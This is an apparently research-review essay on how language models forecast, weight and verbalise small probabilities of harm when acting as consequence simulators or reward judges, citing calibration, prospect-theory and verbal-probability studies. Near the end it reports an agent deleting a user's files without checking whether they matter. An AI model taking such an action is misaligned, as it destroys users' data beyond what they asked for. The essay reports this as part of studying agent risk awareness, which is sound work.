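The sign of the Skew also changed with the task. When seven models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six had a negative Skew. When they rated the significance of opportunities and of risks, all seven had a positive Skew, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as attention to the upside. But an opportunity and a risk can both be highly significant, so those two ratings need not add up to 100.

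### What ten points could mean at 0.2%

The scenarios have plausible answers between 20% and 80%, and models must answer in whole numbers. A model can't give the 0.2% chance of loss in action A, since the nearest permitted answers are 0% and 1%.

Suppose a test with known outcomes found that a model really was optimistic by ten percentage points, giving 40% to bad outcomes that happen 50% of the time. How this optimism would affect the model's forecast of the 0.2% loss would depend on the form of the error.

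| What the model does to the true probability | 50% becomes | 0.2% becomes | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 10 points, stopping at zero | 40% | 0 | A (wrong) |
| Multiplies the probability by 0.8 | 40% | 0.16% | B |
| Multiplies the odds by two-thirds | 40% | 0.13% | B |

The three errors look identical at 50%, but only one of them changes the decision. If a model's optimism reduced the odds by the same factor at every probability, it would have to turn a 50% chance of disaster into 20% to push a 0.2% chance below the tipping point of about 0.05%. A model that is moderately optimistic in the middle range may therefore still account for rare harms, and one with no bias there could still leave them out.

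Skew would be misleading for rare harms. A model that gives the safe result a 99.8% probability and the loss 10.2% overstates the danger about fiftyfold, yet its Skew of +10 would count as optimism. If it gave the loss 0% instead, its Skew would be −0.2, which would count as slight pessimism.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

Optimism no longer cancels once outcomes are known. In the notation above, forecasts are too high on average by a + b for welcome events and by a − b for unwelcome ones, so b is half the difference between the two errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has much of the data needed to calculate this. On 568 resolved Metaculus questions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overstated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. But "yes" can mean a peace treaty or a war, and Spiro sorted the questions by topic, not by whether the event was welcome.

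Models most clearly overestimate good outcomes when they predict success at tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted a 77% success rate for completed work when the actual rate was 22%. Overconfidence in the sense of forecasts too close to 0% or 100% can't explain this error, because it would push the forecast below 22%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every tested model overestimated its success on a set of 1,140 coding tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave each of 100 mathematical conjectures at least a 50% chance of success. It solved nine of the 87 that remained after the researchers removed faulty and already solved problems.

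Models can also overestimate how well people will do. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1's estimates of the chance that a learner would get the next step right were 33 points too high, and 47 points too high when it had more context. One possible cause, proposed in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), is that models learn from a scientific literature that reports successes more often than failures. The paper suggests testing this by having models predict the results of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials, but the test has not yet produced results.

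Skew is a poor predictor of how leniently models judge research plans. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,099 machine-learning proposals sound or weak, based on reviewers' scores for the finished papers, and asked 12 models to judge them. On average, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals. Seven of the 12 models also appear in OptimismBench.

| Model | Skew | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
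|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 49.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.1 | 80.3% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 | 74.0% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 62.8% | 94.8% |

The two Claude models, which were pessimistic as measured by Skew, approved far more weak proposals than GPT-5.4 did. The reviewers had seen results that the models had not, but the models still looked lenient when specialists judged 327 of the proposals without results. The models approved 65% of those the specialists considered unsound. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of weak proposals, but their approval of sound ones also fell from 92% to 36%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under these instructions.

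Some models overestimate the risk of harm. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists in predicting a complication that can follow bleeding around the brain. The model tended to overestimate the risk. It wrongly rated fewer patients as low-risk than the specialists did, but only because it rated fewer patients as low-risk overall.

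In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths in a country's armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The prediction counts below are calculated from Nemkova's accuracy figures.

| English-language news coverage of the conflict | Cases | Escalated | Llama predicted escalation | GPT-4o predicted escalation |
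|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 210 | 53 | 210 | 145 |
| Medium | 330 | 74 | 211 | 128 |
| Heavy | 120 | 5 | 35 | 0 |

Overall, Llama predicted more than three times as many escalations as occurred, and GPT-4o about twice as many. A tendency to overstate the likelihood of whatever event they are asked about could explain why models overestimated both success and harm, although these studies used different models and tasks.

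GPT-4o's zero in the last row means it missed all five escalations, which Nemkova counts as a failure. But only 4% of those cases escalated, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who knew only that rate and had to answer yes or no would also have said "no" every time. Yes-or-no answers don't show risks below 50%, including the 0.2% loss.

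## Whether models weight small probabilities as people do

A correct forecast can still lead to a bad choice, because whoever uses it must decide how much a small chance should count. In the earlier example, action A gains 1 unit but has a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000, and action B gains 0.5 for certain. Two people may both accept the 0.2% figure but choose differently because they give that chance different decision weights, meaning how much it counts in the choice.

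An expected-value calculation weights each outcome by its probability. Researchers infer the weights people use from their choices between gambles. Someone who acts as though a 0.2% risk were 1.35% may still believe it is 0.2%. A language model that judges actions may likewise misjudge a probability, misweight it, or do both.

### The weight people give to a 0.2% loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is the best-known account of how people choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated its weights from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles and sure amounts. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, although its expected value is a loss of only $4. The researchers described the weights with the function

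w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ sets the distortion. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. A γ above 1 does the reverse. The median estimate was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, so the weight of a 0.2% loss is

w(0.002) = 0.01373 / (0.01373 + 0.99862)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.0135

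or 1.35%, almost seven times the probability. The next table gives the weights of other losses.

| Stated probability of a loss | Weight with γ = 0.69 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.02% | 0.28% |
| 0.2% | 1.35% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

The first few rows are extrapolations, because Tversky and Kahneman tested no probabilities below 1%. They describe the function as a good approximation between 5% and 95%.

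Prospect theory also adjusts outcomes, counting losses about 2.25 times as much as equal gains and each additional unit less than the one before. For a loss of 1,000 units, these adjustments nearly cancel, so the loss counts about 982 times as much as a gain of 1 unit. Someone who fits the median estimates would therefore value action A at about −12 and firmly prefer B.

Overweighting can make up for a forecast that is too low. If a simulator puts the loss at 0.02%, a tenth of its true probability, an expected-value calculation favors A. A judge that weights small probabilities as people do would treat that 0.02% as 0.28%, close to the true 0.2%, and choose B. But overweighting can't correct for a loss that the simulator omits.

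### Learning a probability from examples

People overweight small probabilities when they read them, but often underweight them when they learn them from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who have read that figure and a doctor who has vaccinated children for years without seeing a case may disagree about the risk, although neither is misinformed.

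Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. Before choosing, the other half could click two unlabeled buttons as many times as they liked, and each click showed one random payoff. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, and 36% of those who read the description took it, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the share of students choosing the option with the higher expected value differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

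The students who sampled had seen very little. They drew a median of 15 payoffs per problem, from both buttons combined, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006), Fox and Hadar argue that this explains almost the whole gap. They separate three steps at which a rare event can lose influence:

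1. The sample may contain it too seldom, or never.
2. The person may misjudge how often it appeared in the sample.
3. The person may give the judged probability too little weight.

Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates followed the sampled frequencies closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. Tversky and Kahneman's function predicted 63% of choices when applied to the students' estimates, compared with 40% when applied to the true probabilities. So the students seem to have overweighted the small probabilities they knew about, as people usually do, but their samples often did not include the rare event.

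### Models given a stated probability

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) is an early test of language models, now mainly of historical interest. It had nine models compare gambles with sure amounts, as students had done for Tversky and Kahneman. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered consistently enough to analyze. The researchers ran each of 56 gambles 100 times. Neither model distorted the probabilities of gains, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do, giving small probabilities too much weight. The prompt stated each gamble's expected value, so difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain this. GPT-4 Turbo's answers about losses were also less stable than GPT-4's, and it sometimes acted against the strategy it had described.

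Later work found the opposite distortion. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a betting task with colored boxes, models from four companies treated unlikely events as less likely than they were and likely events as more likely. All the models distorted probabilities more than people did.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found both patterns in one experiment. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, repeating each pair 256 times. Prospect theory fit five of the models acceptably by the researchers' criteria. The last column below applies the weighting function to their estimates of γ.

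| Chooser | γ | Implied weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | 19% |
| People (from an earlier study) | 0.685 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 13% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | 0.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | 0.03% |

These differences would matter a great deal in a model used as a judge. A judge with GPT-5 Mini's γ that took payoffs at face value would rate action A above B until the stated chance of losing 1,000 units reached about 6%. Below that point, it would accept the gamble even if the stated probability were correct.

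However, the estimates probably don't describe lasting traits of the models. Even where the fit was acceptable, prospect theory predicted choices only modestly better than random guessing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical probabilities with verbal expressions that each model had treated as about equally likely, the estimates of γ and loss aversion shifted. For most models γ rose, so small probabilities counted for less. The researchers had also told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values and had switched off reasoning in the other models, whereas a judge in normal use would be free to do the calculation.

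The story around a gamble also affects what models choose. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models to choose among a safe, a moderate and a risky option with equal expected values. Each scenario had a version about gains and a version about losses.

| Scenario | Option | Chosen in the gain version | Chosen in the loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Riskiest | 0.8% | 85.6% |
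| Career change | Safest | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Business merger | Safest | 62.4% | 65.6% |

The prospect of loss made the models take more risks in sport and fewer in careers, but hardly changed their choices in business. When Payne removed the story and gave two of the models only the mathematics, the effect disappeared. The championship result may exaggerate the influence of wording, because the team is level in one version but 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other, where a coach has good reason to gamble. Payne did not estimate a weighting function, and no option had a probability below 25%, so the results show the models' general appetite for risk but not how they treat rare events.

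Other text in the prompt can also change how a model weighs losses. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about an experiment whose participants were either averse to losses or unusually willing to risk them, then offered the models the same coin-toss bets. Both models copied the participants' attitude to losses. Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse participants and 0.94 times after reading about the others. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no clear difference. The models also copied loss aversion from scientific abstracts that called it a bias, although in that test the prompt told them to rely only on the text provided. If a consequence simulator's summary mentions how nervous other people were about an action, it might therefore change a judge's verdict even when the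 forecast probabilities stay the same.

Newer models come closer to calculating expected value. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Across all nine models, losses counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains, well below the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Current models are therefore unlikely to have a strong human-like aversion to losses, but 50:50 gambles don't test how a model weights a chance of one in 500.

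### Models given a record of outcomes

A judge that reads rollouts is closer to the students who pressed buttons. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task very like the choice between A and B. One option always paid 0. The other gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. The models made 100 choices and saw what both options had paid after each one. They took the losing gamble in 74% to 90% of trials, depending on the model and how it received the history, compared with 71% for people.

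A small sample can't explain this, since 100 trials contain about ten losses on average. The models reacted mostly to the latest result. They avoided the gamble right after a loss but returned to it one trial later, even when the prompt listed every earlier outcome. In Fox and Hadar's terms, the sample included the rare loss, but the models gave it too little weight when choosing. A model that judges rollouts this way could reach different verdicts on the same set depending on which rollout came last.

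Yechiam and Tarabeih write that language models, like people, overweight rare events they read about and underweight those they experience. They cite separate studies for each half of that claim, so differences between models or tasks could explain the contrast. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, come closest to a direct comparison. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, as gains and as losses. The prompt either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from each gamble.

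| Chooser | γ with stated probabilities | γ with past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The estimates of γ for stated probabilities are too uncertain to show whether models weight a small probability differently when it is stated than when they see a list of payoffs. Taken literally, the estimates would mean that GPT-5.1 overweights a stated small probability and weights it almost correctly in a list, while GPT-4.1 goes from severe underweighting to overweighting. But two smaller reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, made nearly identical choices when the probabilities were stated, and their estimates were 0.82 and 1.16, on opposite sides of 1.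 With only three pairs of gambles, always choosing the higher expected value is consistent with both estimates. GPT-4.1's estimate of 2.17 comes from a fitted model that predicted its choices poorly.

The choices themselves are better evidence. Ge and colleagues compared them with those of an agent that always maximizes expected value. The leading reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closely resembled that agent. When past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 became only slightly less like it, while models built for conversation became much less like it. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. Models therefore seem to have become much better at learning from a list of outcomes since Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, at least if they reason before answering. However, the lowest probability in the test was 10%, so most of the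 lists would have included the rare payoff.

### A number or a set of rollouts

A model can overweight a small probability stated in its prompt and still neglect the same risk when it has to think of the risk itself. When the prompt states the probability, the model only has to weight it. A model forecasting the consequences of a loan must first think of a possible lawsuit and estimate its probability, and it can make a mistake there before any weighting occurs. In KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability of 5.4% to events that happened 19% of the time. Weighting that 5.4% as people do would raise it only to about 12%.

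None of these studies has a model estimate the small probability itself or generate the sample it bases its choice on. A direct test would take a harm with a known frequency and give the same model three versions of the decision. In the first, the model would be told the probability. In the second, it would estimate the probability before choosing, and in the third, it would see its own rollouts. Comparing its choices would show how much influence the harm loses at each step.

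Until someone runs such a test, arithmetic can help decide what to show a judge. The next table assumes that the simulator gives the loss in action A the correct probability and that the judge weights losses as people do.

| What the judge sees | How often | Weight of the loss | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0.2% chance of losing 1,000" | Always | 1.35% | B |
| 100 rollouts without a loss | 82% | 0 | A (wrong) |
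| 100 rollouts with one loss | 16% | 4.0% | B |
| 100 rollouts with two or more losses | 2% | 6.2% or more | B |

A judge who used the observed frequencies as weights would make the same choice in every row. The choice depends on whether the loss appears in the rollouts and hardly at all on how the judge weights small probabilities. Human weights would change the preferred action only for stated probabilities between about 0.002% and 0.05%, where they would favor B and an expected-value calculation would favor A. Stating the probability is therefore safer than showing the judge a modest number of rollouts, provided that the simulator names the harm and the judge does not underweight it as severely as GPT-5 Mini appeared to.

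Rating rollouts one at a time adds a further problem, because the judge must also register how bad the loss is. Besides offering gambles, Marks and Vollberg asked models how gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 would feel. When GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, their ratings grew only as roughly the 0.2 power of the amount. If that pattern continued to larger sums, a loss of 1,000 would rate only about four times as bad as a loss of 1. Even with the loss represented at its true frequency, the average rating would then be

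A: 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 4 ≈ 0.99

B: 0.5^0.2 ≈ 0.87

and A would win. When the models rated all the amounts together in one prompt, the power rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is enough to make B the better choice. The extrapolation from £12 is a long one, and the models' choices between gambles did not reliably follow their ratings of feelings. But a developer who averages separate ratings of single rollouts is relying on the ratings, so it would be worth checking whether the judge scores a ruinous outcome much lower than a merely disappointing one.

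## What "unlikely" means in a model's risk judgment

A consequence simulator that writes in prose will often call a harm "unlikely" without giving a number. Whoever compares the actions then has to decide what probability the word stands for. If a second model compares them, the reward depends on how that model interprets the word.

### Kent's chart

In March 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) board that had worked on the report, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. The board members had all agreed to the wording, but when Kent asked them for their odds, the answers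 ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then drew up a chart to fix the meanings.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" and told readers to take it as about one chance in four. The chart has no phrase for probabilities between 2% and zero, such as the 0.2% chance of loss in action A.

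*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey published alongside Kent's essay, found fair agreement on "unlikely" among 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Their most common figure for the word was 20%, and about four in five answered within ten points of that. The form offered only multiples of ten, so nobody could pick a figure between 0 and 10%.

A more recent survey asked 123 people to put numbers on such phrases. The medians and spreads below come from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022).

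| Phrase | Median | Spread | Median compared with 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | ±15 points | 100 times |
| Improbable | 10% | ±17.5 | 50 times |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | ±17.3 | 25 times |
| Almost no chance | 2% | ±17.0 | 10 times |

People took even "almost no chance" to mean a median of 2%, which is ten times the probability of the loss in action A. Their answers had a spread of 17 points, so some people gave far higher figures. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies that asked people for numbers, found that they took the medical term "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. English seems to have no common phrase that people reliably take to mean one in 500.

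### How models turn words into numbers

Early language models were poor at interpreting these phrases. Sileo and Moens gave GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models, pairs of sentences in which one probability phrase suited the context and the other was off by at least 40 percentage points. GPT-2 picked the right sentence 46% to 50% of the time and RoBERTa 53% to 63%, while people scored 90% to 97%. Two years later, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 still differed from people on 12 of 17 phrases, including "unlikely", where its median was 10 percentage points away from theirs.

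*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. It covered 19 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and eleven phrases from "impossible" to "certain". One prompt asked for the probability of an event described by the phrase, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and a second also asked for a short explanation. Each model answered each prompt ten times per phrase, and the researchers compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

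On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They assigned somewhat higher probabilities to most other phrases. Their average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the sums are about 96% for models and 93% for people, so the gap is smaller for the pair closer to the probabilities of rare harms. Models and people differed most on "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. Two small models, Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, differed most from people on "unlikely" and "improbable".

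Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models convert consistently between numbers and phrases. They asked a model for a phrase to describe a number, then asked the same model in a separate query what number the phrase stood for.

| Model | Average gap between first and second number |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
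| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |
| Answering 50 every time | 25 |

Some gap is unavoidable, because a model that uses a dozen phrases can't give each of a hundred numbers its own phrase. The strongest models come fairly close to the smallest possible gap. But the test used only whole percentages, so it did not measure what happens when a model puts a 0.2% risk into words.

Some errors were much larger. In preliminary tests, models sometimes inverted the scale, giving higher numbers to less likely events, so the researchers defined both ends of the scale in the prompt. GPT-5.4-nano still sometimes inverted it when it had to explain its figure for "impossible". Some of its answers were near zero, but others were 50%, and at least one was 90%. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, after estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

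A model's own beliefs can also change the probability it assigns to a word like "unlikely". In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) told models and 94 people that a named speaker considered a statement "likely", "unlikely" and so on, and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. The correct answer doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, but six of the better models gave figures 7 points lower on average when it was false, and the difference for "possible" was about 50 points. People showed a much smaller difference. A judge that finds a harm implausible may therefore read a simulator's "unlikely" as a lower probability than the simulator meant, before it starts weighing the harm, which defeats the purpose of consulting a separate simulator.

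These tests mostly measure how models interpret a phrase, but a simulator has to choose one. Petridis and colleagues argue that because models assign "unlikely" a higher probability than people do, a person who reads "unlikely" in a model's forecast will infer a lower risk than the model estimated. That follows only if models attach the same probabilities to words when choosing them as when interpreting them. The small gaps for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 make this plausible for those two models.

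In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a number to each expression of confidence in GPT-4o's answers to science questions, based on whether the answers were correct. "Very likely" got 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people, and "almost certain" got 0.68, compared with 0.92. The exact values are unreliable, since the same procedure gave "likely" a value of zero. The study also concerns confidence in answers rather than forecasts of consequences, so at most it suggests that a model's phrases may not track its accuracy.

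### From a word to a reward

Suppose a simulator writes that a loss from action A is "unlikely", and a judge converts the word into a probability p. If the action otherwise gains 1 unit and the loss is L, the reward is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L)

The next table compares a judge that takes "unlikely" to mean 5% with one that takes it to mean 20%. The alternative, action B, still gains 0.5 for certain.

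| Judge's figure | Reward if the loss is 1,000 | Preferred action | Reward if the loss is 4 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −49.05 | B | +0.75 | A |
| 20% | −199.20 | B | 0.00 | B |

For the loss of 1,000, both figures lead to the right choice. But the reward changes by about 150 units from one figure to the other, a hundred times the true difference of 1.5 units between A and B. If the simulator calls the loss "unlikely" in one forecast and "highly unlikely" in another, the wording alone could change the reward by that much. For any loss between 1.5 and 9 units, the choice between A and B also depends on the judge's figure.

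Describing risks in words can also lead a judge to rank two dangerous actions in the wrong order. A simulator might call A's 0.2% chance of a loss "highly unlikely" and another action's 0.02% chance of the same loss "unlikely". If the judge converted these words to numbers using the survey medians, A would get the better reward despite having ten times the risk. Errors like GPT-OSS-20B's would be worse. If A has a 95% chance of losing 4 units and the judge converts "almost certain" to 1%, A's reward rises from −3.75 to +0.95, and A beats B.

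*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes software that compares actions by their possible outcomes and accepts either exact probabilities or phrases from Kent's chart. The lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", is centered on 7%. An expected-value calculation with that figure would put action A at about −69, when its true value is −1.

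So far the words have mostly exaggerated the 0.2% loss, but a judge that rates the prose as a whole, without calculating, might still neglect it. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) found that people took "unlikely" to mean about 19% in one experiment and 24% in another, slightly higher than for "a small possibility". Yet more than 90% completed a sentence containing "unlikely" with a reason why the event would not happen, compared with only about 20% for "a small possibility". The paper also cites a computer game in which people evacuated less often when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". The effect on behavior may not be general, since in another of the paper's experiments the choice of phrase made no difference to people's stated concern about warming. All the participants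 were human, but developers could easily run the same comparison on a model judge.

### Whether severity changes the meaning

People interpret "unlikely" differently for a wart and for a cancer. Part of the reason is the base rate, or how common the event is. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of research on verbal uncertainty, people take the same phrase to mean a lower probability for a rarer event. When experimenters hold the base rate constant, they take it to mean a higher probability for a more severe event.

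Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, seem to have found the reverse. They surveyed 152 students about a hurricane or a few snow flurries reaching Boston in September. Students who read that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" most often put the hurricane at 1% to 10% and the flurries at 10% to 33%. The lower figure for the hurricane may reflect its lower base rate rather than its severity. Patt and Schrag also describe an earlier experiment in which people were told that several illnesses had equal base rates. Their probability estimates rose with severity at first but fell for life-threatening illnesses.

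Severity also affects which words people choose. Other students in the same survey, asked to describe a 10% chance, chose stronger words for the hurricane than for the flurries. Professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia tended to do the same in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024), although the effect varied by country. Patt and Schrag point out that the exaggeration can cancel out, because audiences expect it in talk of disasters and discount it.

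A simulator and a judge may interpret probability words differently. If the simulator chooses words strictly by probability, but the judge assumes the same words mean a lower probability when the event is severe, the judge will underestimate the risk of the worst harms. Belem and colleagues used neutral statements, and Petridis and colleagues gave no context at all, so neither study can show whether models interpret words this way. A test would describe the likelihood of a mild and a severe harm in the same words, state the same base rate for both, and ask the model for the probability of each as a number.

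### Numbers, fixed scales and odds

One remedy is to keep the words but define them. For its 2001 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defined "unlikely" as 10% to 33%, "very unlikely" as 1% to 10% and "extremely unlikely" as below 1%. Other scales define the same words differently. In the guidelines for American intelligence agencies that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities*, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Wintle and colleagues add that people often ignore these guidelines. A developer has more control, and can give the simulator and the judge the same definitions or have a program convert between words and numbers. But the IPCC's lowest category, like a 1% minimum on forecasts, groups a one-in-500 risk with a one-in-a-million risk, so a useful scale for rare harms would need several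 steps below 1%.

Readers don't have to convert a word into a probability when a forecast gives a number. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of information about side effects, found that people overestimated the probability of rare side effects by about 10 percentage points more when they read a verbal label than when they read a number. Even with numbers, at most half of people gave the correct probability. When a forecast includes both, the order matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range. Putting the number first removed that tendency.

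Whole percentages can't express risks below 1%, but odds can, and 1 in 500 is easy to distinguish from 1 in 5,000. A numerical forecast can still be wrong, as Claude Opus 4.5's low forecasts in KalshiBench were, but a developer can score it against outcomes and correct it.

The usual objection is that numbers make forecasters seem more knowledgeable than they are. One of Kent's colleagues complained of "bogus precision", and Kent had already abandoned a chart with eleven grades because the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions. Patt and Schrag add that experts who can't agree on a number may leave a possible disaster out of a report, which is worse than describing it vaguely. These are good reasons not to demand a single exact figure, but weaker reasons to give a model judge only a word, because a reward is a number and the judge has to supply the missing precision itself.

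A range represents a simulator's uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, and it can change the decision. Suppose a simulator gives equal odds that the chance of A's loss is 0.02% or 2%. The average is 1.01%, which makes A worth about −9. If the simulator reported only 0.2%, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one, it would value A at −1. That figure understates the average chance of loss by a factor of about five.

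When nobody can estimate the odds of a harm, Kent's solution was instead to call it "possible", with no adjective, as a signal to make contingency plans. That would work badly with a model judge that turns words into numbers. A judge using the models' average figure of 51% for "possible" would value action A at about −510, and would give the same value to any other action with a possible loss of 1,000 units, however remote the chance.

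## Whether models foresee the harmful side effects of an action

When a user asks for advice, the model has to think of the possible harm itself, whereas a question in a forecasting test names it. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to their brother, and mentions in passing that he has sued two former business partners. The model needs four separate abilities to answer well.

1. The model must know that loans between relatives can end in lawsuits.
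2. It must notice that the earlier court cases make a lawsuit more likely here.
3. It must give the lawsuit a fair probability.
4. It must let the risk influence its advice.

A consequence simulator only has to know, notice and estimate. Acting on the risk is up to whoever, or whatever, uses the forecast.

Most of the evidence comes from software agents. As Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) recount in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, researchers worried about side effects before language models could act, and in 2019 some proposed penalizing agents for making states of the world unreachable. Two benchmarks from 2024 applied this concern to language models. ToolEmu used one model to imitate software tools so that another model's dangerous mistakes would cause no real harm, and R-Judge tested whether models could recognize risks in records of an agent's actions.

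### Knowing a risk and noticing it

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same cases to test whether agents know about a risk, notice it and act on that knowledge. They ran agents on ToolEmu's 144 tasks and kept 328 records in which the agent did something risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers turned each record into three tests.

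- In the knowledge test, the model reads a short, general description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
- In the identification test, it answers the same question about the full record, including the user's instructions and the tools' output.
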